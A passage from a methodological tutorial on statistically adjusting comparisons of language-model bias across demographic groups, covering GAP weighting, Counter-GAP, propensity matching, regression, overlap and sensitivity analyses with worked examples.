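| 4 | 1⅓, 1⅓, 1⅓, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 8 + 12 = 20 |

All three solutions bring the guesser's ratio to exactly 1. With *T* = 2, for example, its accuracy is (2 × ½ + 2 × ¼)/4 = 37.5% for both genders. But the third solution, which the objective correctly rules out, bases the entire feminine score on one passage. If a misspelt name in that passage caused a program to answer wrongly, the program's feminine accuracy would be zero.

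It can't choose between the first two, which tie at 16. (With two types of passage and groups of equal size, every value of *T* between 1 and 3 gives the same total.) A sensible way to break the tie is to compare how much information the weighted passages carry. If all passages are about equally variable, their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

With *T* = 2, the four passages of each gender have an effective sample size of 3. With *T* = 3, the effective sample size is 4 for the masculine passages but only 1.7 for the feminine ones, so the comparison between the groups is noisier.

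An alternative to weighting is subsampling, which discards passages until the groups match. Here, that would leave one two-name and one four-name passage per gender, or four of the original eight. Weighting with *T* = 2 keeps all eight passages and gives an effective sample size of six.

### What weighting changed in GAP

On the weighted test set, the random guesser's ratio rose from 0.849 to 1.000, and the nearest-name guesser's from 0.776 to 1.000. These results confirm that the linear program worked, but they aren't independent evidence that the test is now fair. The random guesser's accuracy depends only on the number of names, and the nearest-name guesser's only on the position of the right answer, so the conditions on the weights make both accuracies equal across genders.

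Kocijan and colleagues re-evaluated 16 real programs, and most of the ratios barely changed. The ratio for BERT, a language model from 2018, went from 0.86 to 0.85. Six of the 16 ratios did not change to two decimal places, eight fell by 0.01 to 0.03, and two rose by 0.02. If the extra names and longer distances had caused the gaps, ratios below 1 should have risen towards 1, but only two of the twelve that started below 1 rose.

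In the formula gap = α + λβ, λ is the difference between the genders in their share of hard passages, and β is how much worse a program does on those passages. A large imbalance can therefore have little effect if β is small. The guessers have a large β because they use only names and distances. A program that uses the meaning of the sentence may have a β close to zero, in which case the imbalance hardly affects its score. The placebo test shows that an imbalance could create a gap, but not that it did so for any particular program. Finding an imbalance in a test set is a reason to recalculate the result, but is not enough on its own to dismiss it.

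Kocijan and colleagues suggest that programs built on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, were more affected than those built on transformers, the design behind today's language models. The evidence is thin, because they tested only three recurrent programs, one of which didn't change, and the largest change was in a version of BERT, which is a transformer.

Researchers still use GAP to test newer models. *DR.GAP* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of 0.6 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for a Qwen3 model, apparently in percentage points, and describes no weighting. Gaps this small are hard to interpret. If a model is right 90% of the time on 1,000 passages of each gender, chance differences between the passages alone give the gap a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The paper's ranges don't include this uncertainty, because they come from repeated runs with different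 random seeds.

In one study, researchers tried to reduce bias by including a worked example in the prompt, and they counted a gender gap closer to zero as an improvement. But zero may be the wrong target on an unweighted test set. If the feminine passages are harder, a model that treats the genders equally should score slightly lower on them, and a method that removes the whole gap may have made the model favour women.

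### What weighting costs

Subsampling GAP to balance either the number of names or the distance alone would have left 75% of the passages, and balancing both would have left less than 70%. Balancing each further feature would probably have reduced the number again.

Weighting avoids this loss but relies heavily on a few passages. The nine largest weights range from 4.84 to 9.72, while the average is 1. All nine belong to masculine passages with many names or a distant answer, because there are few of these to match the feminine ones. These nine are about 1% of the masculine passages but account for 6% to 7% of the masculine score. A program that got them all wrong instead of all right would lose more than 6 points of masculine accuracy, which is larger than many of the gaps researchers want to measure.

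To limit this, Kocijan and colleagues removed passages with more than 15 names and those in which the right answer was the fifth-nearest name or further away. That left 1,670 of the 2,000 passages. The ten largest weights then averaged 3.3 instead of 6.29, although one weight of 7.68 remained. They recommend this trimmed version, which gives nearly the same ratio as the full weights for most programs. The exception is one of the two programs whose ratio had risen. Its ratio was 0.91 before weighting, 0.93 with the full weights and 0.90 after trimming, so its apparent improvement probably came from a few heavily weighted passages.

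Trimming also narrows the conclusion, which no longer covers passages with long lists of names. The researchers chose the cut-offs by looking at graphs of the data, which, like excluding faulty pairs, is reasonable only before anyone has seen the programs' results.

A more basic limit is that the method balances only the features on the list. Kocijan and colleagues tested incomplete lists. When the weights balanced only the number of names, the nearest-name guesser's ratio rose from 0.776 to 0.804. When they balanced only distance, the random guesser's ratio rose from 0.849 to 0.899. The two features are related, so correcting one slightly reduced the imbalance in the other, but most of it remained.

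GAP has other imbalances that nobody has included in the weighting. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "mechanic" and "driver" are associated with masculine pronouns in GAP, and "librarian" and "caretaker" with feminine ones. The film and television characters may be another source of difference.

Balancing everything would be a mistake, however. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of a program whose vocabulary comes mostly from text about men, so feminine passages contain more words it doesn't know. Balancing the number of unknown words would hide a real bias, which is another case of over-control. They therefore designed their objective to leave unlisted features as they were.

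Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) identify a related risk in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They use a more general form of weighting, based on the probability that a case with given features belongs to each group, and warn that it can't separate cases that are hard for any model from cases that are hard only because a particular model learned too little about them. Suppose a model does badly on passages with many names because its training data contained few of them. Weighting would leave that part of the gap out of the score, even though better training could have closed it. It is therefore best to report the unweighted gap alongside the weighted one, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend.

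### Swapping gender within each text

Fiction makes it possible to change a person's gender without contradicting any facts. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, took passages from novels that contain exactly two masculine and two feminine names, and made three more versions of each:

1. In one, the two men swap names with each other, and so do the two women. Everyone's gender stays the same.
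2. In the other two, the men and women swap names, and a program replaces words such as "he" and "gentleman" with their counterparts. There are two ways to pair the men with the women, hence two versions.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the right answer in every version. The researchers discarded a set if the answer was not in the same place in all four versions, or if a version contradicted common sense. They kept 1,002 of the 2,585 sets. Within a set, the number of names, the distance to the answer and the plot are the same for both genders, so nobody has to list these features or calculate weights.

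They then compared three tests of the same program, SpanBERT-large:

| Test | Masculine accuracy | Feminine accuracy | Gap (masculine minus feminine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (Wikipedia, unpaired) | 85.10% | 79.80% | 5.30 |
| Original fiction passages (unpaired) | 75.25% | 78.44% | −3.19 |
| Counter-GAP (fiction, paired) | 77.25% | 75.40% | 1.85 |

In the unpaired tests, the program did better with masculine pronouns on Wikipedia and with feminine pronouns on fiction. The gap of −3.19 points could be chance, since it comes from only about 500 passages per gender and has a standard error of about 2.7 points. But the 8.5-point difference between the two gaps is too large to attribute to chance alone.

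Comparing the two fiction tests is more informative because they use the same books. If the effect of gender is 1.85 points in favour of men and the unpaired gap is 3.19 points in favour of women, the passages that originally had masculine pronouns must have been about 5 points harder for this program. The content of the passages would then matter more than twice as much as the gender of the pronoun.

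Xie and colleagues conclude that unpaired tests exaggerate bias. That may be true of GAP, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because GAP and Counter-GAP differ in source as well as design. Weighting did not reduce GAP's gap for this program either (its ratio went from 0.94 to 0.93), so the number of names and the distance can't explain why GAP's gap is larger than Counter-GAP's. The remaining explanations are unlisted differences between the Wikipedia passages and a stronger effect of gender in Wikipedia's writing style.

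Pairing also lets researchers count changes in individual answers that cancel out in the average. Xie and colleagues found that swapping genders changed whether SpanBERT-large answered correctly in 7.53% of comparisons. But swapping names between people of the same gender did so in 6.04%, which reflects sensitivity to particular names. Only the remaining 1.5 points are evidence of a response to gender.

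Counter-GAP also has selection problems. About half of its passages come from historical fiction, and the method works only for texts that still make sense when everyone's gender is changed, so it probably excludes passages about pregnancy, for example. For real biographies, weighting is still more practical.

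## Matching and regression on features of the text

Researchers often cannot rewrite the texts, and the groups' texts differ in too many ways to balance one by one. They can instead measure the differences they want to remove and adjust for them statistically, mainly through standardisation, propensity scores or regression. All three methods assume that the measured features capture every difference that matters and that every kind of text occurs in both groups.

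### One data set, three methods

In this invented example, a program rates the offensiveness of 200 posts from 0 to 100. Two groups wrote 100 posts each, about sport, work or film.

| | Sport | Work | Film | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: number of posts | 60 | 30 | 10 | |
| Group A: average score | 20 | 10 | 40 | 19 |
| Group B: number of posts | 20 | 10 | 70 | |
| Group B: average score | 30 | 20 | 40 | 36 |

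The raw gap is 17 points, but much of it arises because film posts score high whoever writes them, and group B writes far more of them. Standardisation compares the groups within each topic, then averages the differences using the same mix of topics for both:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_x s(x)\,\big[\bar{y}_B(x) - \bar{y}_A(x)\big]$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the share of topic *x* in the chosen mix. The differences are 10 points for sport, 10 for work and 0 for film. The gap is 6 points with the mix of all 200 posts (40% sport, 20% work, 40% film), 3 with group B's mix and 9 with group A's. Each gap is correct for the collection of posts whose mix it uses.

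Standardisation breaks down when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no features already define 1,024 kinds of text, and most of these would be missing from one group or both. A propensity score avoids this by reducing all the features to one number, the probability that a text with those features comes from group B:

$$e(x) = P(\text{group B} \mid x)$$

In the example, it is 0.25 for sport and work and 0.875 for film. With real texts, researchers estimate it by training a classifier to predict the group from the features, so they must also assume that the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

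They can then match each post by group B to a post by group A with a similar score. This may pair a sport post with a work post, since both have a score of 0.25. Such pairs don't bias the gap on average, because two thirds of the posts with this score are about sport in both groups. If they can reuse posts, they can match every post by group B and the gap is 3, but they have to use each of group A's ten film posts seven times. If they can use each post only once, 60 of group B's film posts remain unmatched, and the gap among the 40 matched pairs is 7.5.

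Weighting keeps all the posts. Each post by group B gets the weight *w* = 1/*e*(*x*), and each post by group A gets *w* = 1/(1 − *e*(*x*)):

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} w_i y_i}{\sum_{i \in B} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i y_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}$$

Group A's film posts get a weight of 8 and its other posts 1.33. Both groups now have the same mix of topics as the full collection, and the gap is again 6. But the ten film posts make up 40% of group A's average, so the group's effective sample size is only 50.

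Regression models the score instead of the group:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{group}} + \beta_{\text{topic}} + \varepsilon_i$$

This gives a gap of 7.2. The equation wrongly assumes that the gap is the same for every topic, and film counts for only 28% of the result because group A wrote so little about it. A more flexible regression lets the gap vary by topic. The researcher uses it to predict each post's score *q* as if either group had written it, then averages the differences:

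$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[q(B, x_i) - q(A, x_i)\big]$$

The result is 6, as with weighting.

The main danger of regression is that it can hide a lack of overlap. If group A had written nothing about film, standardisation would fail visibly, because group A would have no average for film. The simple regression would still give a gap of 10 points, on the assumption that the gap for sport and work also applies to film.

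Keith and colleagues also describe doubly robust methods, which combine regression with weighting. These methods add a weighted average of the regression's errors to its predictions. The estimate is correct if either the model of the group or the model of the output is correct. In the example, the correction brings the simple regression's estimate of 7.2 back to 6.

### Turning text into control variables

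Real posts rarely come with topic labels, so researchers have to create the control variables from the text. If they know which features they want, they can use word lists or classifiers. With a word list, they might count terms that express negative emotion. Word lists are easy to inspect but ignore context, so "not happy" may count as happy. A classifier can use context, but someone has to label examples to train it.

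Researchers who can't name all the relevant features can summarise the whole text instead. They might use word counts, or a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture such as 70% sport and 30% work. An embedding gives a richer summary, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning, so researchers can't easily check what it has captured.

Errors in any of these measurements leave part of the confounding in place. In the first salary example, topic explains the whole $4,000 gap. Suppose a classifier gets the topic wrong in 10% of conversations. Among the conversations it labels as job search, about 5% of group A's and 21% of group B's are really about travel. The adjusted gap is then $1,600 instead of zero. Even with 99% accuracy, a gap of about $190 would remain.

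The errors may also differ between groups. Keith and colleagues point out that language software has itself shown racial and gender disparities, and they consider it an open question how such errors affect the final estimate. A researcher can at least hand-label a random sample from each group to estimate how large the errors are.

They also warn against adjusting for all the available text without any human check, since nobody could then diagnose what had gone wrong.

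### Finding comparable texts

Text matching requires a way to represent each text and a way to measure how far apart two texts are. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) describes a trade-off between the quality and the number of matches, since a stricter standard leaves fewer texts.

Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, match texts on topics and propensity scores together. Matching on propensity scores alone can pair texts that have nothing in common except their probability of belonging to a group, so a reader can't tell whether the matching worked. Matching on topics alone can miss individual words that distinguish the groups.

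They tested the method on 3,201 articles about international relations, keeping the real texts but inventing the group labels and outcomes. They set the true gap to −0.2 and made the use of quantitative methods a confounder, without giving the method labels for which articles used them. The unadjusted gap averaged −0.31. Matching on both topics and propensity scores brought it to −0.22, and matching on either one alone brought it to about −0.23. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap in 83% of simulations when matching on both, but in only 55% with topics alone and 46% with propensity scores alone. On average, the matched sample kept fewer than half of the articles.

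Roberts and colleagues then asked whether articles written only by women are cited less than similar articles by men or mixed teams. In 2013, Maliniak, Powers and Walter had found a gap of 4.7 citations, after research assistants spent more than a year coding the articles' content by hand. Text matching put the gap at 6.5 citations. But the matched articles by women were on average three years older than women's articles in general. Older articles have had more time to be cited, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

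The same researchers recommend reading the matched pairs, and one of their examples shows why. In a study of censorship on the Chinese site Weibo, the method matched two posts about protests in the city of Shifang. One describes a restaurant owner refusing to serve the police, while the other announces that the local government has cancelled the disputed project. The posts share a topic but express very different opinions, so a study of sentiment scores would need to match on opinion as well.

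### Training a model to ignore confounders

Some confounders can't be matched. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, looked for Facebook comments that people wrote because the person they were addressing was a woman. They trained a classifier to predict the addressee's gender from the comment, and treated comments assigned to women with high confidence as possible signs of bias. The same design could test a chatbot, with the user's message in place of the original post and the chatbot's reply in place of the comment.

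Female politicians posted more about sexual assault, so the comments they received were more likely to mention it. To remove such differences, Field and Tsvetkov matched posts by women and men on a propensity score and discarded the unmatched posts. This removed much of the imbalance, but not all of it. Among politicians, the two words most strongly associated with gender had scores of 34.0 and 17.9 before matching, where zero means no association, and the highest scores afterwards were 7.7 and 8.5.

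The people themselves also differed, with nine female tennis players among the public figures but only one male, so a classifier could learn to associate "tennis" with women. Some women's traits have no male counterpart, since Massachusetts, for example, has only one senior senator. Field and Tsvetkov therefore used adversarial training. One part of the network predicted the addressee's gender, while another, the adversary, was trained to detect clues to the particular person. They trained the network to improve the gender prediction while making the adversary fail. They also replaced openly gendered words such as "woman" with neutral ones.

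On comments to people who were not in the training data, adversarial training raised the classifier's accuracy from 63.8% to 65.1% for public figures and from 73.2% to 77.1% for politicians. This is weak evidence that the classifier had learned how people address women in general, because always guessing the more common gender would have been right 64.1% of the time for public figures and 82% for politicians.

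A test on 1,604 reports of microaggressions (subtle slights) was no more convincing. With both matching and adversarial training, the classifiers were 57.0% and 49.9% accurate at identifying the gender-related reports, while always answering "not gender-related" would have been 56.1% accurate. Field and Tsvetkov acknowledge that the names of US states still influenced some of the guesses.

### When the features reveal the group

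A description detailed enough to capture a text's content usually captures the writer's group too. Yang trained a simple classifier to tell AAE from SAE using the hidden states of nine language models, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. Its accuracy ranged from 99.0% to 100%, and was still at least 86% when the models processed the text one character at a time. The texts were versions of the same reasoning problems, so the classifier could not have relied on differences in subject. Adjusting for these hidden states would therefore adjust for the dialect itself.

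A simple case shows what this does to propensity weights. Suppose each group has *n* texts, and the classifier guesses the group correctly with probability *a* for every text. A text that looks typical of its own group gets a weight of 1/*a*, and one that looks typical of the other group gets 1/(1 − *a*). The effective sample size of each group is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 4n\,a(1 - a)$$

With 1,000 texts per group, this gives:

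| Classifier's accuracy | Weight of a text that looks like the other group's | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 960 |
| 80% | 5 | 640 |
| 90% | 10 | 360 |
| 99% | 100 | 40 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4 |

At 99% accuracy, ten texts carry half of their group's total weight. They are also the texts most likely to have the wrong group label, so the result may depend mainly on labelling errors.

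D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, show that overlap is harder to achieve with more features. If every text has at least a probability η of coming from either group, no classifier can be more accurate than 1 − η. For overlap to hold as researchers add features, the average difference between the groups on each feature has to shrink towards zero, unless the features are strongly correlated. Hundreds of tiny differences in wording can together identify the group even if none could alone. Dropping the texts with extreme scores restores overlap but may leave very few texts.

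Poor overlap between groups sometimes comes from how the analysis describes the texts rather than from the texts themselves. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) reports a simulation in which the groups overlapped well on the one factor that mattered but separated once the analysis used features of the full text. A topic label is enough to compare two groups that both write about film but spell differently, but no description will help if only one group writes about film.

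### Using less of the text

The simplest remedy is to describe the text more coarsely, for example with topic labels instead of an embedding. Researchers can also remove words that reveal the group before computing the embedding. Neubrander and colleagues call this masking, and in their simulations it improved overlap and reduced bias. Masking works best when a list of words defines the property under study. Dialect is harder to mask because it also shows in grammar, such as a missing "is".

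Another approach keeps only the information that helps predict the outcome. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, reduce each text to two numbers, the expected outcome if the text had the property under study and the expected outcome if it did not. They then estimate propensity scores from these two numbers alone, which excludes details that reveal the property but don't otherwise affect the outcome.

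They tested this on Amazon reviews with invented outcomes. Their 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, containing the true effect in 57% to 87% of cases, depending on the setting. Intervals from a method that used only the predicted outcomes, without propensity scores, contained it in at most 2%.

They also studied complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days, but after adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was to make such a response 20 points more likely. The true effect is unknown, so the result shows how much adjustment can change an estimate, but not that the adjusted estimate is right.

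This method has an extra risk in an audit of a language model, because the text determines the model's output, apart from random variation. If the researcher's predictor learned to reproduce that output perfectly from the text, it would predict the same output for both groups, so the estimated gap would be zero even if the model penalised dialect heavily.

### Isolated effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, offer a way to compare descriptions of different detail. They define the isolated effect of a property, such as internet slang, as its average effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. Let *a* be 1 if a text has the property and 0 if not, and let *c* be a description of the rest of the text. Their doubly robust estimate, averaged over all the texts in a collection, is

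$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(1, c_i) - g(0, c_i)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_i\,\big[y_i - g(a_i, c_i)\big]$$

Here *g* is the predicted outcome. The weight γ is 1/*P*(*a* = 1 | *c*) for texts with the property and −1/*P*(*a* = 0 | *c*) for the others. Researchers can also average over only the texts that have the property, which requires less overlap because texts without it no longer need counterparts that have it.

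Two quantities describe how well *c* does its job:

$$\sigma^2 = E\big[(y - g(a, c))^2\big] \qquad \nu^2 = E\big[\gamma^2\big]$$

Lin and colleagues call σ² fidelity and ν² overlap, and smaller values of both are better. A more detailed description usually lowers σ² because it predicts the outcome better, but raises ν² because it also predicts the property. In the example with 1,000 texts per group, ν² would be 4 if the groups were indistinguishable and about 101 if a classifier could separate them with 99% accuracy.

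In a test on Amazon reviews with known effects, adding more word categories to the description of the text brought the estimates closer to the truth with little loss of overlap. In a harder test on Reddit posts, Lin and colleagues compared weight loss among users of the drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide, and took a clinical trial's result as the right answer. The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap. Reducing it to 200 dimensions improved the overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. The closest estimate came from using an embedding model to score each post on a set of word categories.

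That result only weakly favours descriptions of intermediate detail. The confidence intervals for all the descriptions included both the trial's result and zero, so the data could not show which description was best.

### Dialect and complexity in stance detection

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* how much a study's results depend on what it balances. Stance detection means deciding whether a text is for or against something, and "zero-shot" means the model gets instructions but no worked examples. The team tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, all now several generations old.

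They used existing tweets about Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Donald Trump with known stances, and labelled the dialect with the TwitterAAE software. This gave 20,575 SAE tweets but only 339 AAE tweets. They then drew random samples of SAE tweets so that both groups had the same size and the same proportion of favourable tweets. Their measure of bias, equal opportunity, compares how often the model recognises a stance that is really there:

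$$\text{EO} = P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, \text{AAE}) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, \text{SAE})$$

The average size of this difference, ignoring its sign, ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. Dubreuil and colleagues describe this as very little bias, but they write in their abstract that language models associate AAE with opposition to Trump, even though they found this pattern only in Flan-T5.

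Chance could account for much of these differences. If the 339 AAE tweets were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each comparison would have about 57 AAE tweets. For a model that is right 80% of the time, chance alone would then produce an average difference of about 0.04. The team repeated the sampling 1,000 times, but this only changed which tweets were selected and added no new AAE tweets.

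Balancing the stances prevents one kind of confounding, but the tweets could still differ in length, subject or how openly they express an opinion. These differences could create or hide a gap. There were 61 SAE tweets for every AAE tweet, so the team could have looked for SAE tweets that closely matched the AAE tweets on these features instead of drawing at random.

The results for text complexity were larger, with average differences of 0.07 to 0.20. Dubreuil and colleagues measured complexity with a standard readability formula, in which higher scores mean easier text:

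$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

In posts from a debating website, most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the text was easy to read. For Mistral the difference reached 0.4. This seems too large to be chance, but it is probably based on few posts. The collection has 626 posts about marijuana, of which 29% oppose it. If the opposing posts are about as readable as the whole collection, only about 19 of them are easy to read.

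Complexity is also hard to separate from content. A post that discusses "legalization" scores as more complex than one that discusses "weed", and the two may make different arguments. The simpler posts may also express their opposition less clearly. Researchers could ask people to judge the stance of each post, then compare posts on which the judges agreed equally often, which would help distinguish a stereotype from a difference in clarity.

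The models' refusals to choose a side are another possible source of bias. Llama gave neither of the permitted answers for 61% of the political tweets. If it did so more often for one dialect, a comparison of the remaining answers would have selection bias.

### Checking the balance

After matching or weighting, researchers should check that the groups have become similar. Keith and colleagues recommend the standardised difference in means, which for each feature *j* is

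$$\text{SDM}_j = \frac{\bar{x}_{jB} - \bar{x}_{jA}}{\text{sd}_{jB}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation in group B. In the example with 200 posts, film makes up 70% of group B's posts and 10% of group A's, so the difference is 0.6/0.46, or 1.3. Weighting reduces it to zero. A common rule of thumb accepts values below 0.1.

Balance checks should ideally include features that the adjustment did not use, because adjustment tends to balance the features it used. Roberts and colleagues matched on word frequencies, so they also compared sequences of characters, which preserve some information about word order. They found that matching reduced the imbalance in the words that best distinguished the groups but increased it in many less informative words. This increase is acceptable if those words have little effect on the output.

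Balance between groups on the average of each embedding dimension is hard to interpret. Researchers can instead check balance on features that people understand, such as length, topic and swearing.

Several other signs suggest that an adjustment has failed. The effective sample size may be a small fraction of the original, or the estimate may change sharply when the researcher removes the few texts with the largest weights. Regression and weighting may give very different answers, often because the regression is extrapolating to texts that only one group wrote. An estimate may also take an impossible value. For several descriptions of the Reddit posts, Lin and colleagues obtained negative estimates of ν², which cannot be negative because it is an average of squares. They attribute the small negative values to noise, but note that a negative estimate can also indicate a severe lack of overlap.

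Researchers can also balance the texts too much. In a study of dialect, for example, they have over-controlled if features such as the habitual "be" are no longer much more common in the AAE texts after the adjustment.

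## Checking whether the result survives

A gap that remains after adjustment may still depend on which identity signal the researcher used, an unmeasured feature, or chance. Researchers can test each possibility separately, mostly without collecting new text.

### Changing the identity signal

If a gap reflects how a model treats a group, it should appear however the model learns who is writing. Tonneau and colleagues tested this for race and gender with their 14.8 million prompts. They took Kearney and colleagues' questions about symptoms, starting salaries and legal rights, expanded them to 14,440 questions, and put them to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (7 billion) and GPT-5.2. They signalled race in four ways:

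- **Name:** a note in the prompt gave the user's name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three published lists.
- **Dialect:** GPT-5 nano translated the question into AAE, and a native speaker checked every part of the translations.
- **Conversation history:** the question followed a conversation by a Black or white American from PRISM or the Community Alignment Dataset.
- **Stated identity:** a note described the user as, for example, "a Black male".

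For each of the nine combinations of task and model, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. The outcome was the suggested salary or the share of "Yes" answers. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios that any signal produced.

| | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.993 to 1.077 |
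| Legal | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 0.959 to 1.024 |
| Salary | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.999 to 1.018 |

In eight of the nine combinations, the gap reversed direction between signals, meaning that at least two signals gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. Many of these reversals are slight, because the definition doesn't require either ratio to differ clearly from 1. For example, Llama's legal advice counts as a reversal even though its highest ratio rounds to 1.000. Only three combinations have ratios both at least 1% above 1 and at least 1% below it.

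Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how often the verdict from a single signal differed from the verdict of the majority of signals. The possible verdicts were a gap favouring Black users, a gap favouring white users, and no gap. A single signal differed from the majority in 32.4% of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6% for gender. For race, dialect differed in six of the nine combinations and conversation histories in five, while names rarely did. But the majority is not necessarily right, because three of the seven or eight signals in each comparison were lists of names that gave almost identical results. Names were effectively counted three times as often as dialect.

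The team then asked the models to guess each user's race. This table shows how often they answered "Black" when the signal was meant to indicate a Black user:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Conversation history | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The rate for conversation histories was under 2% in every model. The conversations still contained some information about race, since when Llama did guess "Black" after a PRISM conversation, it was right 79% of the time, although only half of the users were Black. But explicit guesses are too rare to explain much. OLMo never guessed "Black" from AAE, yet it suggested salaries about 8% lower when the question was in AAE. A model can evidently respond to a dialect even if it doesn't identify the speaker's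 race when asked.

Readability may also influence the answers. Tonneau and colleagues measured it as the US school grade a reader would need to understand the prompt, and it predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Each additional grade raised the suggested salary by $110 with Llama and $400 with OLMo, but lowered it by $254 with GPT-5.2. With millions of answers, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, and readability explained only about 0.1% of the variation in Llama's salary suggestions for the same question. The regression also had no term for the type of signal. Conversation histories raised the grade level by about five and AAE lowered it by 0.7, so the readability effect may partly reflect other differences between the signals, such as length.

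Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six signals across seven models. They tested 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or ethnicity, and counted how many showed a significant difference between groups:

| Signal | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) | 1 of 24 |
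| Conversation history written by people | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Yet the answers under different signals correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These findings are compatible, because a high correlation mostly reflects differences between the questions. A model will suggest higher pay for a surgeon than for a cashier under any signal. Adding $500 to every suggestion for one group would create a gap without changing the correlation.

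Stating an identity can also change what the question means. When users stated their age, the models recommended up to $5,000 more to older people, perhaps because a higher age suggested more professional experience. Kearney and colleagues had found that recommendations made after real conversations were slightly lower for older people.

The result for conversation histories calls for caution because Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control for their content. Their test also treated every answer as a separate observation, so one unusual conversation, repeated before hundreds of questions, could make a difference between groups statistically significant.

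OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) uses real ChatGPT requests and changes only the user's name. The name made no difference to the overall quality of the answers. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found differences that reflected a harmful stereotype in around 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% of cases in some domains with older models. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the result for race is less certain. This is good evidence that ChatGPT seldom stereotyped users by name, but a name swap cannot detect bias against the way people write.

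More realistic signals of a user's demographic group are harder to isolate, as with found text in general. Few people state their race when they ask for salary advice. Conversation histories are common, but they also differ in topic, length and tone. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that occur in real use, measuring what else each one changes, and reporting the results for each signal separately.

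A researcher who finds a gap in suggested salaries after real conversations can also add different names to those conversations and rerun the model. If the names change the suggested salary by $20 and the original gap was $360, names are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The model could still be inferring identity from the conversation itself, but topic and style would be the first things to investigate.

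### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

No analysis of found text measures everything. A researcher can, however, calculate how much a missing feature would have to matter. Suppose some conversations mention a professional qualification, which changes the suggested salary by β dollars, and the researcher has not measured this. In the formula gap = α + λβ, α is still the effect of group B's identity signals, but λ is now the difference between the groups' shares of conversations that mention a qualification. The omitted-variable bias is λβ. If the analysis adjusts for topic, λ also has to be adjusted for topic. The hidden feature explains the whole gap when α is zero. For a gap of $360, these combinations would be enough:

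| Effect of the hidden feature on salary | Difference in frequency between the groups |
|---|---|
| $900 | 40 percentage points |
| $1,800 | 20 percentage points |
| $3,600 | 10 percentage points |

Comparing these figures with measured features shows how plausible they are. For Gemma, the favourable and unfavourable halves of all topics differ by about $1,350, so a hidden feature with an $1,800 effect would have to make a larger difference than that. If no measured feature has an effect that large or differs by 20 percentage points between the groups, a single hidden feature is an unlikely explanation.

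Several small hidden features are harder to dismiss. Ten features that each add $600 and are each 6 percentage points more common in group B would also produce a gap of $360 (10 × $600 × 0.06). Features of wealth or education often occur together in this way. Hidden features can also make a real gap look smaller.

### E-values

For error rates, researchers can use the E-value, a measure from epidemiology. If group B's error rate is *RR* times group A's, with *RR* above 1, then

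$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

A hidden feature that is *E* times as common in group B, and makes errors *E* times as likely, is just strong enough to explain the whole gap. If one of these ratios is smaller than *E*, the other has to be larger.

In the invented example of the review classifier, the error rates were 8% for group A and 11% for group B. The ratio is 1.375 and the E-value is 2.09. The actual cause was that group B wrote twice as many negative reviews, which were four times as likely to be misclassified. In general, two ratios *r* and *s* can explain the gap only if

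$$\frac{r\,s}{r + s - 1} \ge RR$$

Here 2 × 4 / (2 + 4 − 1) = 1.6, which is more than 1.375, so negative reviews could explain the gap even though one ratio is below 2.09.

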